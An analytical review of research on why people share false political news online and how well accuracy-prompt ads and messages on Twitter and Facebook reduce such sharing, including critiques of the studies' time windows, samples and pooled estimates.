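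Prior beliefs could also produce the correlation. People who think the Democrats are corrupt are likely both to dislike them and to believe false stories about their corruption.

The number of false stories people share also depends on how many they see. Suppose Anna and her Republican neighbour Ben each share 2% of the false stories they see that suit their side. Ben sees 100 such stories a month and Anna sees 10. Ben will share two a month and Anna will share one every five months, so he shares ten times as many even though they are equally willing to share them.

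Grinberg and colleagues tried to account for this by estimating how often people shared a link after it appeared in their feeds. Among links from sources on a person's own side, they found no significant difference in sharing rates between liberals and conservatives, or between fake news sources and other sources. This suggests that much of the party gap comes from differences in exposure. It also suggests that the reliability of a source on people's own side made little difference to whether they shared its links, much as in the survey experiments.

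But this analysis left out the supersharers, who did most of the sharing. People also choose whom to follow, so hostility may affect what appears in their feeds. If Ben follows angry partisan accounts because he dislikes Democrats, adjusting for his exposure would remove part of the effect of his hostility on what he shares.

The causation might also run the other way, with hostile news making people more hostile. In *New study suggests that people share fake news on Twitter* (2021), one of the researchers told PsyPost that they were "reluctant to make strong causal claims" from correlational data. That reluctance is hard to reconcile with their paper's title, which calls partisan polarization the "primary psychological motivation". The experiment by Calianos and colleagues randomly varied hostility and found no effect on sharing, but the change in hostility was small.

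I think the Twitter data show that a lack of knowledge and reflection can't explain much of who shares fake news. But they don't establish that most sharers weighed accuracy against party and chose party. Hostility also predicts sharing mainstream news, so it better explains why people share partisan news than why they share *false* partisan news.

In *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, Marie and Petersen combined a study of 1,308 Twitter users with two online experiments on another 3,372 people. Partisans shared news that suited their side partly because they expected like-minded followers to approve, and held back when they might upset followers who disagreed. However, *Partisans neither expect nor receive reputational rewards for sharing falsehoods over truth* finds that falsehoods bring no more approval than true stories.

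### Do people share what they say they would?

Most of the experiments on accuracy prompts measured only what people said they would share. Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, compared such answers with actual sharing on Twitter. They took 75 political headlines from two of their earlier surveys, along with the responses of 993 Mechanical Turk participants who had not seen an accuracy prompt. They counted how often each headline was tweeted or retweeted between January 2016 and March 2019, and found at least one tweet for 68.

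Headlines that more survey participants said they would share received more shares on Twitter. The correlation is 0.44 in the paper's abstract and 0.47 in its results section. Either way, the survey answers account for about a fifth of the variation in Twitter shares (measured on a logarithmic scale because a few headlines got far more shares than the rest). An increase of roughly 20 percentage points in the proportion of participants willing to share a headline was associated with about ten times as many Twitter shares.

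This is evidence that survey answers contain information about which stories are popular, even though Twitter shares also depend on bots, timing and who posts a story first.

The correlation doesn't show that prompts that work in a survey will also work on Twitter. Nobody in the survey data had seen a prompt, and the researchers didn't give one to anyone on Twitter, so the correlation would be the same whether prompts could halve false sharing there or do nothing.

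By analogy, if you asked people at home what they would order from a menu, you could probably predict that the burger would outsell the salad. You might also find that a calorie note made them more likely to choose the salad. But in a noisy restaurant, with friends ordering burgers, they might never read the note. The survey would correctly predict the more popular dish but overestimate the effect of the note.

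Mosleh and colleagues give the same warning about interventions. They also compared headlines rather than people, so they couldn't tell whether the participants who said they would share a story were the ones who would. A survey could correctly rank headlines by how often they are shared even if many participants were wrong about what they themselves would share.

### What sharers say about their motives

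Perach, Joyner and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do People Share Political Information and Misinformation Online?*, messaged 2,300 Twitter users who had recently shared political stories that fact-checkers disputed. They offered each user £10 or $10 to explain why they had shared the story and whether they had thought it was correct. Only 60 took part, and the researchers analysed answers from 59 of them.

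Forty-three said they had believed the story. Six said they had known it was false, and another six said its truth didn't matter. The rest gave no clear answer. Many gave several reasons for sharing. Thirty-seven people mentioned group loyalty or political belief ("I'm anti trump", one wrote), 24 mentioned morality, and 16 mentioned humour. Eleven played down the harm of sharing something that might be false.

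This appears to support the confusion-based account. But the 43 people who said they believed the story they shared may include some who never considered whether it was true and were embarrassed to admit it, and others who knew it was false and didn't want to say so. Only 2.6% of the people contacted responded, and the proportions may also be quite different among those who didn't.

Perach and colleagues gave 470 Americans who share political content a list of 92 possible motives. The most popular were benevolent, such as standing up for what is right, creating awareness and informing people. On average, participants rated wanting to create chaos or to "destroy other people" near the bottom of the scale.

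The less popular motives were better at predicting false sharing. The researchers grouped the answers into six clusters, and three of them predicted whether people said they had ever deliberately shared false political information:

| Cluster | Examples | Odds of deliberate false sharing, per one-point increase |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | revealing secret plots, balancing media bias | × 2.00 |
| Attack or manipulation | causing chaos, manipulating what people think | × 1.82 |
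| Entertainment | being funny, relieving boredom | × 1.75 |

For someone with average scores on every cluster, the model's estimated probability of having deliberately shared a falsehood is about 9%. With an awareness score one point higher, it is about 17%. The large cluster of benevolent motives, which the researchers call "prosocial activism", didn't clearly predict either deliberate or accidental sharing of falsehoods.

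The awareness result is interesting because these people may see themselves as serving the truth. Someone who thinks the press hides important facts might share a doubtful story "just in case". She might sincerely say that accuracy matters a great deal to her, and reminding her of it might make her more eager to share.

*Who knowingly shares false political information online?* reports that 14% of 2,001 Americans surveyed in 2022 said they shared political information they believed was false. People also share false stories to mock or correct them, so fewer than 14% may have meant to deceive anyone. For *The Amplification of Exaggerated and False News on Social Media*, Chadwick, Vaccari and Kaiser (2025) avoided this ambiguity by asking people in Britain about sharing meant to spread misleading news rather than correct it.

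Careless answers, a real risk in online surveys, can also inflate estimates of uncommon behaviour. If one person in ten answered a yes-or-no question at random, about half of them would say yes, adding about five percentage points to the estimate. In *Individual differences in sharing false political information on social media*, which used a short version of the motives questionnaire, the researchers discarded 134 of 718 responses because the pattern of identical answers looked inauthentic.

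### Sharing false news and being misled by it

None of this shows whether using social media makes people believe more falsehoods. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) examined that question with two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the COVID-19 pandemic. Both combined repeated surveys with records of participants' online activity. Garrett's statistical models separated differences between people from changes within the same person over time. This helps because heavy users may differ from light users in many ways, such as age and interest in politics.

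Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary use makes most people much worse at judging what is true. But the finding is about use in general, and most of what people see isn't false news. In Grinberg and colleagues' panel, fake news sources made up only 1.18% of the political links in an average person's feed. An average over everyone could hide a harmful effect on the few people who see a lot of false news.

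Garrett's result is also compatible with the finding by Epstein and colleagues that thinking about sharing makes people worse at judging headlines. That effect appeared during a single survey and could fade without changing what people believe months later. Garrett's study also doesn't show whether people who share false news believe it, since a platform could have many users who share falsehoods carelessly and few who come to believe them.

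### What the records leave out

Most of these studies classify a link as fake based on the website it leads to, because researchers can't check thousands of articles by hand. But unreliable sites sometimes publish accurate stories, and people can use stories from reliable newspapers to mislead. *Scientists demonstrate how reliable news sources are weaponized to spread falsehoods* (Petrova, 2026) describes research finding that frequent sharers of fake news also share factual reports from reputable outlets to support false claims. For example, someone might post a true report of a death after vaccination as proof that the vaccine is deadly. Studies based on website ratings would count that post as sharing reliable news, so they may miss some of the more skilful deception.

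Researchers also rarely know what people saw and decided not to share. Grinberg and colleagues had to estimate each person's feed from a sample of tweets by the accounts that person followed, and couldn't tell which of those tweets the person read.

The samples also leave people out. The two voter panels include only Twitter accounts that researchers could match to a registered voter, and Osmundsen and colleagues could study only people who agreed to hand over their tweets. People who knowingly spread lies might be less likely to agree. Most of the data come from American politics on Twitter between 2016 and 2020. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues warn that supersharers may have changed since then, because the site, now called X, has seen its users change substantially.

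## Field experiments with accuracy prompts on Facebook and Twitter

Survey experiments can't show whether a reminder about accuracy changes what people post to a real audience. Researchers have tested this on Facebook and Twitter, first with private messages and later with advertisements.

### A message from a cooking account

Pennycook and colleagues ran the first field test of accuracy prompts as the final study in their 2021 paper. They identified 136,379 Twitter users who had retweeted links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. Twitter let an account send private messages only to its followers, so the researchers created accounts with harmless names such as "CookingBot" and followed the users. About 8% followed back. After excluding likely bots and people who posted too few or too many news links, the researchers were left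 with 5,379 users.

Each user got one message, which thanked them for following and asked how accurate a single non-political headline was. The researchers didn't need a reply, because they hoped reading the question would be enough to make people think about accuracy.

Twitter allowed each account to send only about 20 messages a day, so the researchers sent them in daily batches and chose each user's day at random. They then compared what people shared in the 24 hours after their message with what people still waiting for one shared in the same 24 hours. If Anna's message came on Monday and Ben's on Thursday, Ben would be part of Anna's comparison group on Monday. In this stepped-wedge design, everyone eventually gets the message, and both groups see the same day's news.

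The researchers scored the links people shared using fact-checkers' trust ratings of 60 news sites, on a scale from 0 to 1. Infowars scored 0.02, Breitbart 0.16, Fox News 0.39 and the *New York Times* 0.93. Before the message, the links users shared averaged 0.34. The message raised this average by 0.007, counting days when people shared no rated links as days with no change. On days when people would have shared rated links, the average rose by an estimated 4.8%, from about 0.34 to 0.36.

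The researchers also report that sharing discernment, the number of links to mainstream sites minus the number to misleading ones, was 2.8 times as high after the message. It rose by 0.059 links per user per day, or about one link a day for every 17 people who got the message. These figures imply that discernment started at only about 0.03 links per user per day.

The message improved the quality of retweets without comment, which made up 72% of the data. It did not improve quality when people wrote their own post or added a comment. This fits the inattention-based account, since people probably think more before writing something. But people who comment may also be more committed to the story, and a reminder might do little to change their minds.

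The researchers had registered several analysis plans in advance, but later realised that none of them allowed a valid comparison. The plans left out days when a user shared no rated links, which were more than half of all days. If the message led some people to post nothing instead of a dubious story, leaving out those days would change the messaged group's average even if nobody shared better news.

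The researchers ran 192 analyses with different measures and statistical models, and found a significant improvement in 82.3% of them. The improvement was significant in 98% of the analyses of retweets without comment, compared with about two-thirds of those that included all tweets. The result therefore doesn't depend on one choice of method, although all 192 analyses used the same users and messages.

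### One hour on Facebook

Platforms could easily show accuracy prompts as ads, though they are unlikely to send them from fake cooking accounts. In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024) report one trial by researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, and four Twitter experiments by an academic team.

The Facebook trial ran in January and February 2023 with 33 million American users. Over three weeks, the treatment group saw an average of 3.2 ads about accuracy in places where the control group saw ordinary ads. Some people saw tips for thinking critically, and others saw a nine-second video that told them to check for accuracy. A third group saw one of three things, chosen at random: the tips, a question about how much accuracy mattered to them, or a message that 88% of Americans think accurate news is important.

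The researchers counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of ordinary users or Facebook's software had flagged it. This let them judge individual posts instead of whole websites, although the software could make mistakes. Their main analysis covered the hour after each person's first accuracy ad. For people in the control group, the hour began when that ad would have appeared.

The ads had no detectable effect on the 93.5% of users who had shared no misinformation in the week before the trial. The table shows what the other users did, based on counts from the paper's supplement.

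| People who had shared misinformation the week before | Accuracy ad | Ordinary ad |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,063,530 | 1,064,781 |
| Shared misinformation within the hour | 22,684 | 23,318 |
| Per 10,000 people | 213 | 219 |

The ad therefore stopped 5.7 in every 10,000 of these people from sharing misinformation in that hour (95% confidence interval: about 2 to 10), a 2.6% reduction. In the whole sample, including people who hadn't recently shared misinformation, the ad stopped about 4 in every 100,000.

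The ads seemed to reduce mainly the sharing of misinformation. Among people who had shared misinformation before, the number of misinformation posts fell by 2.9%, while other posts fell by 0.6%, a drop that could be due to chance. In a survey after the campaign, people who had seen the ads were 1 to 3 percentage points more likely to recall thinking about accuracy on Facebook. Only about 2% of people answer such surveys, but the result fits the idea that the ads worked by drawing attention to accuracy.

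### Three weeks on Facebook

The ads had no detectable effect over the full three weeks. About 72.5% of the earlier sharers in each group shared misinformation at least once.

That might suggest that the effect disappeared after an hour, but counting people isn't a sensitive way to find out. Someone who held back on Monday and shared a different false story on Friday would count as a sharer, just like someone who shared both. Counting posts avoids this problem, but the hour after the first ad was a tiny part of the trial. In the control group, it accounted for only about 0.5% of the misinformation posts from all three weeks. If each of the 3.2 ads cut sharing by 2% for one hour, roughly the first-hour effect among all users, the three-week total would fall by

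3.2 × 0.5% × 2% ≈ 0.03%

The estimated fall among all users was 0.15%, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. Even with 33 million people, the trial was therefore far too small to detect a series of one-hour effects in the three-week total, but its estimate makes a lasting 2% reduction very unlikely. Lin and colleagues conclude that prompts need to be much more frequent.

### Three ads a day on Twitter

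The academic team tested frequent prompts between October 2021 and April 2022. Their main analysis combined three experiments with 75,763 very active Twitter users. One group had shared links to low-quality sites and another had tweeted about the "deep state". The third, mostly Canadian, had used hashtags linked to a truckers' protest against COVID-19 vaccination rules.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of each group to an ad campaign lasting 8 to 22 days. These users saw about three ads a day, drawn from 50 different silent videos so that people wouldn't tire of them. The outcome was the number of retweets linking to low-quality sites or, for the Canadian group, the number of protest hashtags in retweets.

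People assigned to the campaign shared 3.7% less of this content than the control group (95% confidence interval: 1.3% to 6.0%). But only about 60% of them saw any of the ads. If the ads had no effect on people who never saw them, the whole reduction must have come from the rest:

3.7% / 0.6 ≈ 6.2%

The paper's more exact figure is 6.3%. Its abstract gives the result as "3.7% to 6.3%", but the two figures measure different effects. The 3.7% is the effect of being assigned to the campaign, and the 6.3% is the effect on people who saw at least one ad.

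A protest hashtag isn't necessarily misinformation, since someone can call for a prime minister to resign without saying anything false. When the researchers instead counted links to low-quality sites in all three experiments, the reduction fell from 3.7% to about 2.4% but was still statistically significant.

The effect showed no sign of fading during the campaigns and didn't differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. The ads had no clear effect on how much other content people retweeted. But they had no detectable effect on the *proportion* of retweets that linked to low-quality sites either, a measure the researchers had registered in advance. A direct comparison found that the ads reduced low-quality retweets relative to other retweets, but the result was only narrowly significant (p = .040). The evidence that people shared less low-quality content is stronger than the evidence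 that it made up a smaller proportion of their retweets.

### The fourth Twitter experiment

The fourth and largest experiment included 81,290 users who had shared links to low-quality sites in the past, but not in the three weeks before the researchers selected them. Those assigned to the ads shared 1.6% *more* low-quality content than the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all four experiments combined, the estimated reduction was 0.8%, which could also be due to chance.

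Lin and colleagues argue that this experiment should be treated separately from the others, because a prompt can't reduce sharing among people who wouldn't have shared misinformation anyway. The Facebook trial supports this argument, since its ads had no detectable effect on people who hadn't recently shared misinformation. But Lin and colleagues decided how to combine the Twitter experiments only after collecting all the data.

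The explanation also doesn't fit the fourth experiment very well. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 0.6% reduction to a 3.9% increase, so a reduction of 3.7% is unlikely. If the users had shared almost no low-quality content, the estimate should have been much less precise. They probably shared a fair amount, and the ads didn't noticeably reduce it. Perhaps they had different reasons for sharing it, or the other three experiments overstated the effect.

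Later accounts of the research tend to omit this experiment's result. Glauser (2026) writes in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that the Twitter study used data from over 157,000 users and found a reduction of up to 6.3%. The four experiments had 157,053 users in total, but the 6.3% comes from only three of them. The article cites the 2024 preprint, and no journal version seems to have appeared since.

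Tech and Social Cohesion's *what we know about reducing misinformation* calls the evidence for accuracy prompts convincing because of these trials, and says the prompts could reduce resharing of misinformation by about 6%. This figure is the most favourable of the main ones, and applies to very active Twitter users who had recently shared dubious content and saw at least one ad from an intensive campaign.

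### When the result depends on the time window

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tested an inoculation video about emotional manipulation instead of an accuracy prompt. They ran two Twitter ad campaigns targeting 967,640 followers of accounts that had posted misinformation. Half were meant to see the 30-second inoculation video, and the other half were meant to see a video about how children learn.

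The inoculation video had no clear effect on what people posted or retweeted. In the first study, about 0.47% of each group's tweets with links led to unreliable sites.

Most of the targeted users probably never saw either video. To protect privacy, Twitter used "fuzzy matching", which meant that its ads reached only about 30% of the people on the researchers' lists, along with other users it chose itself. Only about a quarter of those targeted were shown a video:

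30% × 25% = 7.5%

The researchers couldn't tell which 7.5% of the group saw the video. Even if it had cut unreliable sharing by 10% among those people, the average for the whole group would have fallen by only 0.75%. The researchers sensibly conclude that their result is better evidence of how hard it is to deliver the video than of whether it works.

The same policy may have affected the accuracy ads, since the Twitter experiments ran between these two campaigns. Lin and colleagues don't mention fuzzy matching. If it sent some of their ads to people outside their lists, fewer than 60% of the treatment group saw one, and the effect on those who did was larger than 6.3%.

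Roozenbeek and colleagues then used their noisy data to show how a researcher could find an effect that isn't there. They compared people's retweets before and after the second campaign began, using windows of 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours on each side, as well as the whole period. Over the whole period, the groups differed significantly on most of the emotions measured. In shorter windows, the significant differences were in different emotions, and some effects changed direction. In the one-hour windows, almost all the effects disappeared.

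Because so few people had seen the video, most of these "effects" were probably noise. A researcher who could pick the window after seeing the results might have reported a success or a harmful side effect. If an intervention did nothing and a researcher ran five independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result would be

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Overlapping windows aren't independent, so the true risk would be somewhat lower, but still well above 5%. Roozenbeek and colleagues say earlier research has used various windows, sometimes without registering them in advance. They cite both the 2021 message experiment and the trials of accuracy ads.

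### Did the prompt trials choose convenient windows?

The objection applies most clearly to the Facebook trial. The paper describes preregistrations for three of the Twitter experiments but none for Facebook. It also gives no results between one hour and three weeks, so readers can't tell whether the effect was still there after three hours or a day.

But there are good reasons to think the one-hour result isn't due to a lucky choice of time window. An hour is a reasonable guess at the length of a browsing session, and the researchers also published the disappointing three-week result. The p-value for earlier sharers was .004. Even if the researchers had tried twelve windows and reported only the best, multiplying the p-value by twelve to correct for this would give .048, just under .05.

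The one-hour window on Facebook also began when each person's ad appeared, or would have appeared. In the inoculation video study, the windows began when the campaign launched, so a one-hour window included many people who hadn't yet had a chance to see the video. That study's unstable results are therefore weak evidence that the Facebook result is noise.

The 2021 message experiment used a 24-hour window because messages were sent in daily batches, so the window doesn't look like it was picked to favor the result. However, all 192 analyses used that window, so they can't show whether the effect lasted only one hour or would have lasted three days.

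The experiments with Twitter ads covered each whole campaign, so the researchers had less room to pick a favourable period. A bigger concern with these experiments is how to combine the four of them. The team had also planned to study what the Canadian group shared after the ads stopped, but didn't do so, so how long the effect lasts is unknown.

A future trial could largely avoid the problem by preregistering several time windows, each starting when a person sees the prompt, and reporting the results for all of them. The results would also show how quickly the effect fades, which would help a platform decide how often to repeat the prompt.

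### From a prompt to a post that nobody shares

Roozenbeek and colleagues also explain why an intervention that works in a survey might barely change what people share on a platform. They set out six conditions, each of which leaves fewer people for the intervention to affect:

1. Some people share misinformation.
2. Some of them share it by accident or out of ignorance, not because they are strongly motivated to.
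3. Some of those people are open to this kind of intervention.
4. They notice it and take it in.
5. They come across misinformation while the intervention is still affecting them.
6. They would have shared that misinformation without the intervention.

Even if Anna passes the first three, the prompt changes nothing if she scrolls past the ad without reading it. It also changes nothing if she reads the ad on Monday but has forgotten it when she sees the chef story on Wednesday, or if she sees the story a minute after the ad but was never tempted to share it.

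Accuracy prompts are also limited because they do little about stories that people sincerely believe. Among people in the second condition, they can therefore help the careless more than the misinformed.

Roozenbeek and colleagues think very few people share misinformation by accident or out of ignorance. They cite Osmundsen and colleagues' Twitter study, which emphasised partisan hostility, and Ceylan and colleagues' work on habit. But neither study measured whether people were thinking about accuracy when they shared real posts, so it is still uncertain how many people share misinformation by accident or out of ignorance.

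A survey meets several of the conditions by design. Everyone gets the prompt, sees false headlines within minutes and has to say whether they would share them. Suppose a prompt reduces false sharing by 10% under these conditions, about the average in the survey experiments. On a platform, suppose only half of the people notice the ad, and only half of the false posts they would have shared appear before its effect wears off. The reduction would be

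10% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%

That is close to the Facebook result, which shows that the survey and Facebook results are compatible. But I chose the two halves for illustration, and many other combinations would give the same answer, so the calculation can't show which conditions matter most.

Lin and colleagues point to other reasons why field experiments find smaller effects. First, the experiments can't measure misinformation perfectly. If a quarter of the posts that Facebook flagged were true and the prompt didn't affect them, a 4% reduction in false posts would look like a 3% reduction. Second, people in the two groups can influence each other. If Anna sees a prompt and doesn't share the chef story, a friend in the control group may never get the chance to share it. The prompt has then reduced sharing in both groups, but the trial measures only the difference between them.

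*Battling the coronavirus ‘infodemic’ among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria*, the Facebook Messenger experiment mentioned earlier, falls between an ordinary survey and a field experiment. Participants used a real platform, but they were answering a chatbot's questions. Accuracy nudges reduced misinformation sharing by 4.9%, or 2.3 percentage points.

### Can such a small effect be useful?

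Hause Lin, who led the research on accuracy ads, told Glauser that better prompts, designed to reach more people over longer periods, could have a much larger effect. According to the article, 6% of millions of people is a significant impact for a low-cost intervention. But the effect in the Facebook trial was smaller, and the cost depends heavily on who sees the ads.

On Facebook, it took about 1,750 ads to stop one person who had previously shared misinformation from sharing it in the next hour. Showing the ads to everyone in a sample like the trial's would take about 26,000 ads to stop one person. Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, paid about 3.4 cents for each ad shown on X, formerly Twitter. At that price, stopping one person on Facebook for an hour would cost about $60 with targeted ads and about $900 without targeting.

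Facebook wouldn't have to buy its own advertising space, although it would lose whatever another advertiser would have paid. It could also put reminders in a banner or a pop-up, which might cost less and be harder to ignore. But nobody has yet shown in a large trial that such reminders work better, and people may find them more annoying.

Repetition could make the total effect larger. The Twitter ads kept working throughout the campaigns, perhaps because people saw many versions. The longest campaign lasted only 22 days, though, so it can't show whether people would still pay attention after six months.

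A small change in sharing might also have a larger effect across a network. If Anna doesn't share the chef story, her followers are less likely to see it and pass it on. In computer simulations by Pennycook and colleagues, cutting people's chance of sharing a false story by 10% reduced the number of people who saw it by at least 10%, and by up to 40% in some networks. Lin and colleagues add that ranking algorithms may show a post to fewer people when it gets fewer shares. These arguments are reasonable, but none of the trials measured how far misinformation spread.

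The benefit also depends on how prompts affect the few accounts that share most false news. In the Twitter experiments, the estimated effect was weaker for people who had previously shared more low-quality content, although this could be chance. The main analysis also capped extreme values, which limited the influence of the heaviest sharers. Without the cap, the estimated reduction was about 4%, but its 95% confidence interval ran from nearly zero to about 8%. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how prompts affect the heaviest sharers.

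The best argument for accuracy prompts may be that they can appear before anyone has checked whether a post is false. Lin and colleagues found that people almost entirely stopped resharing posts after fact-checkers had identified them as false and Facebook had labelled them. That is a much larger change than any prompt has produced, although it comes from a before-and-after comparison, and some posts might have stopped spreading anyway. But a label can't help until somebody has checked the claim, and platforms can't label messages they can't read, such as those in encrypted chats.

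### Other trials and the problem of access

Kurek and colleagues tried to change whom people follow, which could have a longer-lasting effect than a reminder. In February 2025, they showed ads on X to followers of five accounts that spread health misinformation. Some ads asked people to follow the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Others promoted Those Nerdy Girls, a group of scientists who explain health research. Half of the ads used a neutral message, and half encouraged people to break out of their information bubble.

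X showed the ads 28,582 times, and people clicked on them 296 times, or about 1%. Fewer people than that probably saw them, since X counts repeat showings. The most successful ad combined the CDC with the message about bubbles and had a click rate of 1.6%. Those Nerdy Girls gained only three followers, at a cost of about $164 each. The CDC declined to share its list of followers, so the researchers couldn't count how many it gained.

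The trial shows that these ads were an expensive way to persuade people to follow better sources. It provides little evidence about accuracy prompts, which require much less of people because they can think twice about a post without clicking on an ad or trusting the CDC.

Other interventions have made people use the platform less. Roozenbeek and colleagues describe a quiz about spotting fake accounts that led participants to retweet less of everything for a week. Glauser reports on a 2026 study in Nigeria, where people who saw celebrity videos against ethnic hatred were less likely to share hateful content but also tended to spend less time on Twitter. Platforms that earn money from attention may not want either drop in use. Accuracy prompts have an advantage here because none of the trials found a clear fall in people's other sharing.

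Researchers outside the companies would now struggle to repeat the Twitter experiments. Kurek and colleagues found that a list of an account's followers, once free, seemed to be available only with a subscription starting at $42,000 a month. The tool for showing ads to chosen users was also broken from October 2024 to January 2025. Roozenbeek and colleagues had to abandon a third study in 2023 when the money in their advertising account disappeared.

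Meta still has the data to run another Facebook trial, but it announced in January 2025 that it would end its partnership with outside fact-checkers and rely on notes from users. Fact-checkers' decisions were one of the three ways the 2023 trial identified misinformation, so a new trial might have to measure its main outcome differently.
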